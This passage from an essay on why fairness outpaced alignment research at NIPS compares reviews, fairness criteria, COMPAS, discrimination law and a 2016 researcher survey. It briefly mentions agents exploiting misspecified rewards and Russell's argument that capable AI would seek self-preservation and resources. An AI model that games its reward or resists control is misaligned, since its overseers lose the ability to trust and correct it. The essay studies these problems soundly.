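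The remaining reviewer noticed that the learned reward did not always match the game's real score, so an agent could earn a high reward while doing something senseless. This is a central concern of alignment research, but the reviewer raised it as an ordinary technical question about whether the method worked.

Two less clear-cut papers are also relevant. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) trains an agent to do reasonably well under the worst reward function consistent with an expert's demonstrations. Reviewers complained about its restrictive assumptions, its likely difficulty with larger problems and missing experimental details. One reviewer still liked that a mainly theoretical paper included any experiments, even in two toy settings. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) concerns a machine that acts for two people with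 different beliefs, and one reviewer called its problem extremely relevant for many applications.

The six alignment papers counted earlier don't include these two or the one on interruptions. Adding all three, along with the borderline *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, would raise alignment's total at NIPS in 2017 and 2018 from four papers to eight, compared with at least 18 on fairness. On this generous definition, fairness's lead at NIPS could be little more than two to one.

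Reviewers often objected that alignment papers had only toy experiments, and they continued to do so after 2018. In 2020 the conference accepted two papers on side effects, the damage that an agent does while pursuing its task. Some reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) initially objected that it tested its method only in grid worlds, but the authors' reply satisfied them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) avoided this objection by running larger experiments. Its reviewers agreed that the experimental results were significant and discussed dropping the theory section altogether.

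### How often reviewers called the problem important

The next table counts reviewers who called the problem or topic important, or used an equivalent word such as "acute" or "paramount". It covers the five NIPS papers that met the earlier rule for alignment research and the four fairness papers discussed above.

| Paper | Field | Reviewers | Called the problem important |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* | Fairness | 6 | 4 |
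| *Counterfactual Fairness* | Fairness | 3 | 1 |
| *On Fairness and Calibration* | Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* | Fairness | 3 | 1 |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Alignment | 4 | 0 |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | Alignment | 3 | 1 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | Alignment | 3 | 1 |
| *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* | Alignment | 3 | 0 |
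| *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* | Alignment | 3 | 0 |

That makes 8 of 15 fairness reviewers and 2 of 16 alignment reviewers. If we also count reviewers who called the problem relevant, or who called the paper or its main insight important, the gap narrows to 9 of 15 against 5 of 16.

These figures should be read with caution because they compare all the NIPS alignment papers that met the rule with a small, unusually well-known selection from more than 20 fairness papers. Reviewers' opinions of the same paper are also not independent, since they all read the same introduction. A vivid opening account of a biased court system may lead several reviewers to use the word "important".

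Reviewers could also leave the problem's importance unmentioned without denying it. Among the reviewers of the five alignment papers, only the one who wanted better motivation for the 2016 game left it as an open question. Most of the others just discussed the method. Such silence could still keep a borderline paper from being accepted. The reviewer who gave *Counterfactual Fairness* a weak accept cited the paper's importance as the reason for being positive at all. An alignment paper with the same weaknesses might have been narrowly rejected if its reviewer had no view of its importance.

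### Did anyone object to the subject itself?

The two comments closest to such an objection were about borderline papers. One reviewer of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the paper about an agent that tries not to surprise the person it serves, valued the theory and thought the opening examples motivated it well, but found them too broad to explain how the algorithms would work in practice. The reviewer called the examples "a little too 'strong AI' to be helpful", using a common term for machines with general, human-like intelligence, and wanted a more concrete one. Another reviewer also asked for a more concrete example, but didn't mention strong AI.

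The other, sharper remark came from a reviewer of *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, who admitted to not being an expert but called the word "safe" misleading. The reviewer explained that safety in reinforcement learning and robotics normally means keeping an agent out of dangerous situations while it explores. The paper used the word as people do in "AI safety", which the reviewer considered "largely a non-technical or popular press use of the term". A second reviewer also thought the paper was more about robustness than safety, but did not criticise AI safety in general.

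The first reviewer's comment shows that the vocabulary of AI safety could count against a paper, but it is weaker evidence of hostility to the underlying research. The reviewer suggested describing the paper's subject as "robustness to misaligned goals", which is close to a definition of alignment. The reviewer seems to have accepted the problem but disliked its label, partly because another line of research was already using the same word.

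No reviewer of these papers mentioned superintelligence, human extinction or the authors' ties to safety organisations, though some authors had such ties. The version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* put online in December 2017 (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) names both MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity's long-term future. The work on negotiable reinforcement learning grew out of an earlier paper by Andrew Critch, a MIRI research fellow, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2017).

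The reviewers did not mention these ties, but this is weak evidence that they did not care, because submissions were anonymous. A reviewer could have found both ties with a web search, but would then have had good reason not to mention them in a review.

None of the 16 reviews was openly hostile to the subject, which is somewhat more informative. If one reviewer in five would have objected to alignment research as such, and these objections had no effect on acceptance, the chance of finding none in 16 reviews would be about 3%. But if every objection had led to rejection, none would appear in the published reviews, however common they were.

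One harsh review did not always lead to rejection. NIPS accepted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* although a reviewer thought its proofs were faulty, and the Occam's razor paper although a reviewer doubted that it would have much impact. If many reviewers had openly considered alignment an illegitimate subject, at least one or two of them would probably have said so in the reviews of accepted papers. But a reviewer who disliked the subject could have complained about toy experiments instead, and nobody could tell this apart from a sincere technical objection.

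### Papers and reviews missing from the record

The reviews are limited evidence of how reviewers responded to speculative framing, because authors presented all the main alignment papers at NIPS as research on rewards or on inferring preferences. Reviewers could assess these papers without taking a position on far more capable future systems.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) do not mention safety in the abstract of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* published in the NIPS proceedings. In another version of the abstract, on Microsoft's website, they warn that giving an agent only high-level goals could "lead to unsafe AI". It is unclear which version came first or why they differ, and the reason may have nothing to do with reviewers. But if authors routinely removed such language before submitting, published reviews would contain few objections to it even if many reviewers disliked it.

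Some alignment papers left no public reviews. Evans's slides, *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, describe *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018) as a submission to NIPS 2017. The paper came out the following year at a conference on autonomous agents. *Trial without Error* reports experiments in which a person watched an agent play Atari games for four hours, and a learned system then took over blocking catastrophic actions. When the catastrophes were simple, the system prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning.

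NIPS probably rejected the paper, though the authors may have withdrawn it. It had an algorithm, experiments and a comparison with standard reinforcement learning, so it was not the sort of essay that NIPS's guidelines discouraged. Its reviews would help show whether a conventional alignment paper could fail because of its subject, but they are private.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, publishes reviews of rejected papers on the website OpenReview. In 2018, ICLR seems to have rejected *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, a paper on machine teaching, a subject at the edge of alignment research, because the manuscript included the authors' names, according to a blog post of the same name (danieltakeshi, 2018). ICLR's *Reviewer Guidelines* state that reviewers must not know who wrote a submission. This case is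 therefore not evidence about reviewers' opinions of alignment. Comparing ICLR's rejected alignment and fairness papers from 2018 and 2019 would be a much better test than reading more reviews of accepted papers, because it would include papers that reviewers disliked.

Even for accepted papers, NIPS published the reviewers' comments without their scores. A reviewer can praise a problem and still give the paper a middling score, and may call the problem "important" only to be polite. Only a few reviewers stated a recommendation such as "weak accept", so we can't calculate how many points, if any, a fairness paper gained from its subject. The area chairs' reasons for these decisions are also missing.

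## Did fairness fit the form of a machine learning paper better?

The main alignment papers at NIPS looked as much like machine learning research as the fairness papers did. Both had formal definitions, theorems or algorithms, and experiments. But fairness researchers also had public datasets, standard measures and published methods to improve on, which alignment researchers mostly lacked, so a new group could write a fairness paper quickly. This probably explains part of why there were more fairness papers, but it is weaker evidence of what reviewers preferred.

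### How a fairness paper was built

Many fairness papers of the period followed the same plan. Researchers took a standard classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. They added a constraint that expressed a definition of fairness, proved a result about the best classifier that satisfied it, and used public data to measure how much the constraint reduced accuracy.

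*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, is a good example. Let Y be 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if the applicant would default. Let Ŷ be 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if not, and let G be the applicant's group, A or B. Equalized odds requires that

Some fairness goals fit the form of a machine learning paper well because they could be written as conditions on a classifier's predictions, then met with an algorithm and tested on data. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (2016) defined one such condition, equalized odds, which for two groups A and B can be written as P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Here Ŷ is the prediction, Y is the true outcome and G is the person's group, so both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive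 rate. The paper also showed how to adjust an existing predictor to meet this condition and tested the method on credit score data.

The y = 1 equation covers true positive rates, and the y = 0 equation covers false positive rates. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only the y = 1 equation.

The paper proposes these criteria to replace demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor, which equalized odds always allows.

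Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 18 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 7 |
| True positive rate | 48/60 = 0.8 | 18/30 = 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 8/40 = 0.2 | 7/70 = 0.1 |

This lender violates both criteria. People who would repay have an 80% chance of getting a loan if they are in group A, but only a 60% chance if they are in group B. The false positive rates also differ, so equalizing only the true positive rates would achieve equal opportunity but might not achieve equalized odds.

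The paper also shows how to correct such a lender without retraining its model. The correction changes some decisions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the original decision and the applicant's group. With two groups, there are four probabilities to choose. The constraints and the expected loss from mistakes are both linear in these probabilities, so finding the best correction is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly.

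In the example, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best correction refuses about 22% of the applicants the lender had approved in group A and approves one in 16 of those it had refused in group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.625 and a false positive rate of about 0.156. The share of correct decisions falls from 80.5% to about 74.5%. Equal opportunity lowers it slightly less, to 75.5%. The lender refuses a random quarter of the applicants it had approved in group A and changes no decisions in group B.

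A reviewer can check all of this. The rates come from a few counts, and nobody needs to see inside the lender's model to calculate them. The optimality claim is a theorem with a short proof. The paper also proves that if a lender starts with a risk score close to the best possible one, the corrected classifier will be close to the best one that satisfies equalized odds. NIPS listed the paper under existing subjects, including classification and learning theory, whose specialists could judge such proofs without a background in discrimination.

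"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" finally measured how much profit a lender would lose by meeting each fairness criterion. It used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, taken from a Federal Reserve report and often called the FICO data, with figures for four racial groups. The hypothetical lender profited from a loan if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds was expensive because the lender had to be as inaccurate with every group as it was with the group whose scores were least informative.

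### How other researchers built on it

The next authors had clear weaknesses to work on. Correcting decisions after training does not always produce the most accurate fair classifier, and the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, an ICML paper, avoided both problems by building the constraint into training. For equalized odds, their method looks for the classifier with the lowest error such that, for every group g and outcome y,

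|P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y)| ≤ ε.

The number ε sets how much unfairness to allow. The method trains an ordinary classifier, checks which constraints it breaks, adjusts the penalty for approving people in the affected groups, and trains again. After many rounds, it has a collection of classifiers and picks one at random for each decision. The paper proves that the resulting error exceeds that of the best fair classifier only by a term that shrinks as the training data grows, usually in proportion to 1/√n for n examples.

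They then tested the method against three older methods, including the correction by Hardt and his co-authors, on four datasets: Adult (US census records for 48,842 people), COMPAS (7,918 criminal records), a study of 20,649 law students, and a Dutch census. The new method generally matched or beat the older ones. Most of the older methods also reduced unfairness a good deal with little loss of accuracy, so the improvement was useful but modest.

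Other authors soon varied the same ingredients. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) proposes another fairness criterion, inspired by equal opportunity. *Fair Regression* (2019) applies the reductions idea to models that predict a number instead of a class. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) adds differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what a model's output can reveal about any one person. Each paper could take much of its set-up from earlier work and concentrate on what it changed.

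### How the alignment papers were built

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, turned alignment into a game for two players, a person and a robot. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function that depends on a parameter, θ, representing what the person wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random. The person sees its value, but the robot knows only how likely each value was. Both players then act, watch each other's actions, and receive the same reward.

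Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed in either behavior. The paper proves that the best pair of strategies can be found by solving a planning problem with a single decision-maker. The robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most cooperative games with hidden information, although it can still be very hard. The proof assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the paper admits is unrealistic with real people.

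Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from demonstrations by assuming that the person performs the task as well as possible. More surprisingly, the paper proves that the person can sometimes get a better outcome by performing the task less well in the demonstration, even if the robot makes this assumption.

In its example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two items of either kind or one of each. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A person who thinks only about the first move makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects the person to act this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9.

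If the person instead makes one of each, the first move is worth 1. But the robot concludes that the person values the two items equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

The experiment tested the same idea on a small grid. A simulated person steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstration also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either three or ten features, teaching demonstrations did significantly better than expert ones on all three measures.

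The experiment included no human teachers. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, points out that people may find it harder to teach a robot optimally than to perform the task well, because they also have to think about how the robot learns.

*Inverse Reward Design*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, starts from a reward function that a designer has already written. The paper assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In symbols,

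P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well the robot would do, by the intended reward, if it followed the written reward in the training environment. The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then reverses the formula and gives the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt paths and never thinks about lava. The reward the designer intends might give lava a score of 0 or −10. Both would lead to the same behaviour in training, where there is no lava, so the robot cannot tell from the written reward which one the designer meant. When it later meets lava, it plans for the worst case and would take a detour that loses 3 points. A robot that took the written reward literally might drive straight through the lava.

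"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method by counting how often a robot entered lava in Lavaland, a grid world built for the purpose. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. The method largely avoided lava in the simple versions, where the robot had a separate sensor reading for each kind of terrain. It also did well in a harder version, where the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square. Every method did much worse when a classifier first had to label each square as grass, dirt or target.

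The paper acknowledges three limits. Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the paper does not test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the method expects.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the reward comes from a person's choices between pairs of clips. A neural network gives each moment of a clip a predicted reward, and the method adds these up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the probability that the person prefers the first is

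exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 3 and 2, for example, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip about 73% of the time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The real reward was hidden from the agents, and in the games the on-screen score was blacked out. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well on the robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were mixed. Agents trained on human choices beat the standard method at the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an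 hour.

### Was formality the difference?

Reviewers could check these alignment papers in much the same way as fairness papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a formal problem, theorems, and an office-supplies example that a reader can work out by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* has an explicit probability model and a baseline. The preferences paper has little theory, but its experiments are larger than those in most fairness papers. Agent foundations research was more mathematical than most fairness research but almost never appeared at NIPS, mainly because its researchers published elsewhere.

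Formality may well have been necessary, since every accepted paper discussed here had an algorithm or a theorem. But it cannot explain why there were so many more fairness papers.

The experiments differed more. *Inverse Reward Design* used two grid worlds made for the paper, and a sceptical reviewer might wonder whether they had been designed to suit the method. The baseline was also weak, because an agent that takes its reward literally cannot notice unfamiliar terrain. Beating it does not show that the new method is better than other ways of being cautious, and the experiment did not include any of those for comparison.

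Fairness papers used data that other people had collected. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* examined 558 fairness papers from 2014 to June 2021 and found that 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit, a set of bank records from the 1970s. The survey suggests that these datasets became standard because influential early work used them, and each later paper that used them gave other researchers more reason to do so. According to the survey, using them also showed that researchers knew the field's customs and had not invented data to fit their algorithm. The FICO data gave equalized odds a memorable first demonstration, but fewer than ten of the papers used them.

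Shared data also made it easy to start doing fairness research. A student could download the Adult dataset, run the correction by Hardt and his co-authors as a baseline, and test a variation on it. Someone who wanted to improve on *Inverse Reward Design* would first have had to rebuild Lavaland or invent another test, and then persuade reviewers that the test mattered.

Alignment researchers knew about the problem. In a review of NIPS 2016 published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Krakovna called two new collections of environments from DeepMind and OpenAI promising for testing safety. The field's own shared tests, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, did not appear until 2017.

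The preferences paper is a partial exception. Its Atari games and robot tasks were already standard tests in reinforcement learning, and agents trained on the real reward provided a demanding comparison. The experiments were not especially expensive to repeat. The paper estimated that 5,000 human comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. But it did not test any earlier preference-learning method on the same tasks, so readers could not see how much of the improvement was due to its own method. Two reviewers complained that too little was new. In both fields, adapting a familiar method was a quick way to write a paper, but reviewers did not always receive the result well.

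Alignment researchers did build on one another's work, though often by changing the theory. The preferences paper describes its method as a case of the cooperative game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) combines the game with models of how people teach and learn. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two mismatches. In one, the person is trying to teach but the robot takes their behaviour at face value. In the other, the robot looks for a lesson the person didn't intend. It proves that the first pair does at least as well as the second in any game with a shared reward. To write papers like these, a researcher had to learn a new framework, whereas a fairness researcher could start with a classifier and a table of data.

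Alignment research also faced a more basic obstacle to shared tests. A fairness researcher can compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, but an alignment researcher wants to know whether a system has learned what a person really wants. The problem exists because usually nobody can write that down. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" could measure success precisely only on tasks that had a real score, which was hidden from the system. For the backflip, which had no such score, the paper had to rely on videos and let readers judge.

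### How much can shared data explain?

The timing weakens this explanation. The German Credit dataset had been public since 1994 and Adult since 1996, and fairness researchers were publishing influential work by 2009, yet the field produced few papers until about 2016. Datasets alone were not enough. ProPublica's COMPAS data and the definition of equalized odds, both published in 2016, gave researchers a topical problem and a simple measure. But the COMPAS data attracted attention largely because they concerned real defendants, so it is hard to separate the effect of having the data from the effect of studying present harms.

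The survey's counts cannot show whether benchmarks helped make fairness popular, because they include several years after it had become popular. A growing field tends to develop standard datasets, so the benchmarks may have been as much a result of fairness's popularity as a cause of it.

Results on shared datasets were also less comparable than they seemed. The COMPAS data need a lot of cleaning, and researchers had no complete standard procedure for it, so two studies could test their methods on different records from the same dataset. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues, which found that fairness methods' results depended on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. The 2026 paper also notes that most studies still use one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit.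 These datasets helped researchers produce papers but were less useful for finding out which method was best.

Shared data probably increased the number of fairness submissions by making papers easier to write. It might also have raised the acceptance rate, since reviewers can more easily trust a comparison on a familiar dataset, but the published programmes are not enough to separate the two effects.

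### Did fairness researchers make the problem too easy?

One objection is that fairness fitted the form of a machine learning paper only because researchers had removed the hardest parts of the problem. Most of them studied a single yes-or-no decision and a few groups. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* warns that statistical definitions protect the average member of a group but guarantee little to any individual. The corrected lender in the earlier example satisfies equalized odds partly by refusing loans at random to people in group A, including some who would have repaid. It does almost nothing for people in group B who would repay but still cannot get a loan.

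The standard datasets also had simplifications. In Adult, the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which has little practical use, and measures of fairness change a lot if that threshold changes. In German Credit, single men share a code with women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex. Many papers nevertheless used sex as the protected attribute, some after a 2019 report explained the error.

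Hardt and his co-authors showed that their own criterion, equalized odds, has a fundamental limit. In one of their scenarios, a lender's score uses race directly, or a proxy for it such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In another, the score uses only wealth, which determines repayment but differs between racial groups. Many people would judge these lenders differently, but Hardt and his co-authors constructed the two cases so that scores, outcomes and race have the same joint distribution. No test that uses only those three variables, including equalized odds, can distinguish the lenders. They therefore recommended equalized odds as a way of finding possible problems and said that passing it does not prove a system fair.

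Reviewers noticed such simplifications and accepted the papers anyway, as the reviews of the equalized odds paper show (NIPS, 2016). Two years later, a reviewer of a paper that reinterpreted equalized odds in causal terms wrote that there might be no universal definition of fairness, and asked only that authors give a convincing reason for the definition they propose (NIPS, 2018).

Reviewers accepted large simplifications in alignment papers as well as in fairness papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes one person whose wishes never change, and *Inverse Reward Design* assumes a simple formula for the designer's mistakes. But the simplifications in fairness research were easier for other people to reuse. Fairness researchers could calculate a score on data they already had by treating recorded outcomes as the truth, even though those outcomes are an imperfect guide to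 it. Alignment researchers had no comparable record of what people really wanted.

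## Did present harms and existing law help fairness, and did talk of future AI hurt alignment?

Fairness researchers could point to people whom existing systems had harmed, and to laws that courts had enforced for decades, while alignment researchers argued mostly from systems that nobody had built. Surveys suggest that this difference mattered. Most machine learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey agreed that alignment was an important problem, but nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

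### ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS

On 23 May 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Julia Angwin and three colleagues into COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Courts in several states used such scores to help decide bail or sentences. The article opened with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, was rated high risk. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, was rated low risk. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for another theft.

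The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new charges over the following two years. The main results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
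| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle rows, which show that COMPAS made different mistakes about the two groups. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the last row was the right test. A medium or high rating meant roughly the same thing for Black and white defendants, so Northpointe considered the system fair.

Both sides had their figures right, and within months researchers had proved why. Take a group in which a share p reoffends. Let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, counting a high-risk flag as a positive, and PPV the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend. Counting the people in each category gives

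FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

With the reoffending rates in Broward County, a system with a PPV of 60% and a TPR of 70% in both groups would still wrongly flag about 49% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 30% of the white ones. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect system cannot equalize PPV, TPR and the rate of wrongful flags. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this argument in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a related result about risk scores. *On Fairness and Calibration* started from these results.

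A newspaper-style investigation gave theorists a puzzle they could state in one line and the public already cared about. Alignment had no comparable event. The boat that went in circles in a video game clearly illustrated a badly specified reward, but it hurt nobody.

The timing limits how much the ProPublica article can explain. NIPS closed submissions for 2016 on 20 May, three days before the article appeared, so it cannot have prompted any of that year's fairness submissions. It may have influenced reviewers, who read the papers over the summer. One expert reviewer of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* cited the article, though as a reason to think the paper less original. NIPS published about three times as many fairness papers in 2017 as in 2016. The increase is consistent with the article having inspired new work, but the field was already growing.

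### What discrimination law supplied

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised the second form in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These rules applied to everyone but excluded Black applicants at a far higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court ruled against the company without requiring proof that it meant to discriminate.

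A disparate impact case about employment has up to three stages. The worker shows that a practice affects groups unequally. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defence succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have served the same purpose.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for the opening stage. They generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule was written for hiring, but the arithmetic is the same for loans. The lender in the earlier example approved 56% of group A and 25% of group B, a ratio of 0.45, which is far below 0.8. To meet the rule while still approving 56% of group A, it would have to approve about 45% of group B.

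The law gave computer scientists a list of the groups that mattered, so they did not have to defend their own choice. It also gave them a number to calculate and a threshold to compare it with. Companies had a reason to care because they could be sued. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), a data-mining paper, Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formal definition and tested for possible violations by measuring how well the other data predicted a person's group. The following year, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* opened with the point that machine learning increasingly affected decisions covered by anti-discrimination law.

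The work that did most to connect the two subjects was *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2016 law review article by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst that had circulated in draft since 2014. It went through the steps of building a model and showed how discrimination could enter at each one:

- An employer has to define a "good" employee. If it chooses people who stay in the job for a long time, it may exclude groups that tend to leave sooner for reasons unrelated to their ability.
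- Past decisions may serve as training labels. A London medical school automated its admissions by copying earlier choices, and its program continued to mark down women and applicants with foreign-sounding names.
- The data may miss some people. Boston collected reports of potholes from an app on residents' smartphones, which risked neglecting neighbourhoods where fewer people owned one.
- The available features may be too crude to separate good candidates from bad ones within a disadvantaged group.
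- Harmless-looking features may reveal race or sex, even if the model never uses either directly.

Machine learning researchers could recognise each of these as a problem of labels, sampling or features. Barocas and Selbst doubted that existing law would catch much of the discrimination they described, because an employer can often defend a model that predicts job performance as a business necessity, even when its predictions reflect past injustice. This left a gap for technical researchers to work on, and perhaps made the subject more attractive to them than it would have been if the law had simply specified what engineers had to do.

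### Where the formal criteria left the law behind

The best-known fairness criteria did not implement disparate impact law. The table applies the four-fifths rule to the same lender before and after the two corrections described earlier, and to a lender that predicts repayment perfectly.

| Lender | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 25% | 0.45 |
| Corrected for equal opportunity | 42% | 25% | 0.60 |
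| Corrected for equalized odds | 44% | 30% | 0.68 |
| Perfect predictor | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |

The four-fifths rule depends only on who is selected, while equalized odds also depends on who would have repaid a loan. In that respect, equalized odds is closer to the later stages of a legal case, when an employer tries to justify its practice. But a court considers evidence about the business and its alternatives, which no single formula captures.

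Using some fairness methods might even have been illegal. The correction for equalized odds treats applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores based on race or sex, so an employer that adopted the method could have faced a disparate treatment claim.

COMPAS, the most famous case in fairness research, was largely outside this body of law. The best-known rules, those on disparate impact in hiring, do not govern sentencing, and under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), someone who challenges a government practice as unconstitutional discrimination has to prove intent.

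The law probably helped fairness research more by supplying vocabulary and motivation than by specifying what fairness required. It cannot explain the timing, since the four-fifths rule was nearly 40 years old when fairness became popular at NIPS. The change around 2016 was that companies and courts were using more learned models, and journalists and scholars had connected those models to familiar legal wrongs.

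### What machine learning researchers thought of alignment in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the best evidence of how the people who wrote and reviewed conference papers saw the alignment problem. It reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The two conferences drew many of their reviewers from recent authors, so this is a reasonable, if indirect, sample of reviewers' opinions.

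The survey did not use the word "alignment", but it quoted an argument by Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley alignment researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the full passage. Russell writes that the danger of advanced AI is its ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that a system's goals may not match human values, which are hard to specify, and that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it complete its task. A system that optimises some variables will also often push others to extremes, even if people care about them. Russell compared the result to the story of King Midas.

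Respondents then answered three questions about this problem:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, very important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%, less 41%, as valuable 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
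| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, as hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |

So 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, but only 36% thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought the problem was important but less valuable to work on than other AI problems.

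Most survey respondents accepted that there was a problem, but 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than other work. That people should work on it now was one of the conclusions safety researchers especially wanted them to draw. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, was therefore too generous to alignment research when it described the results as broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments".

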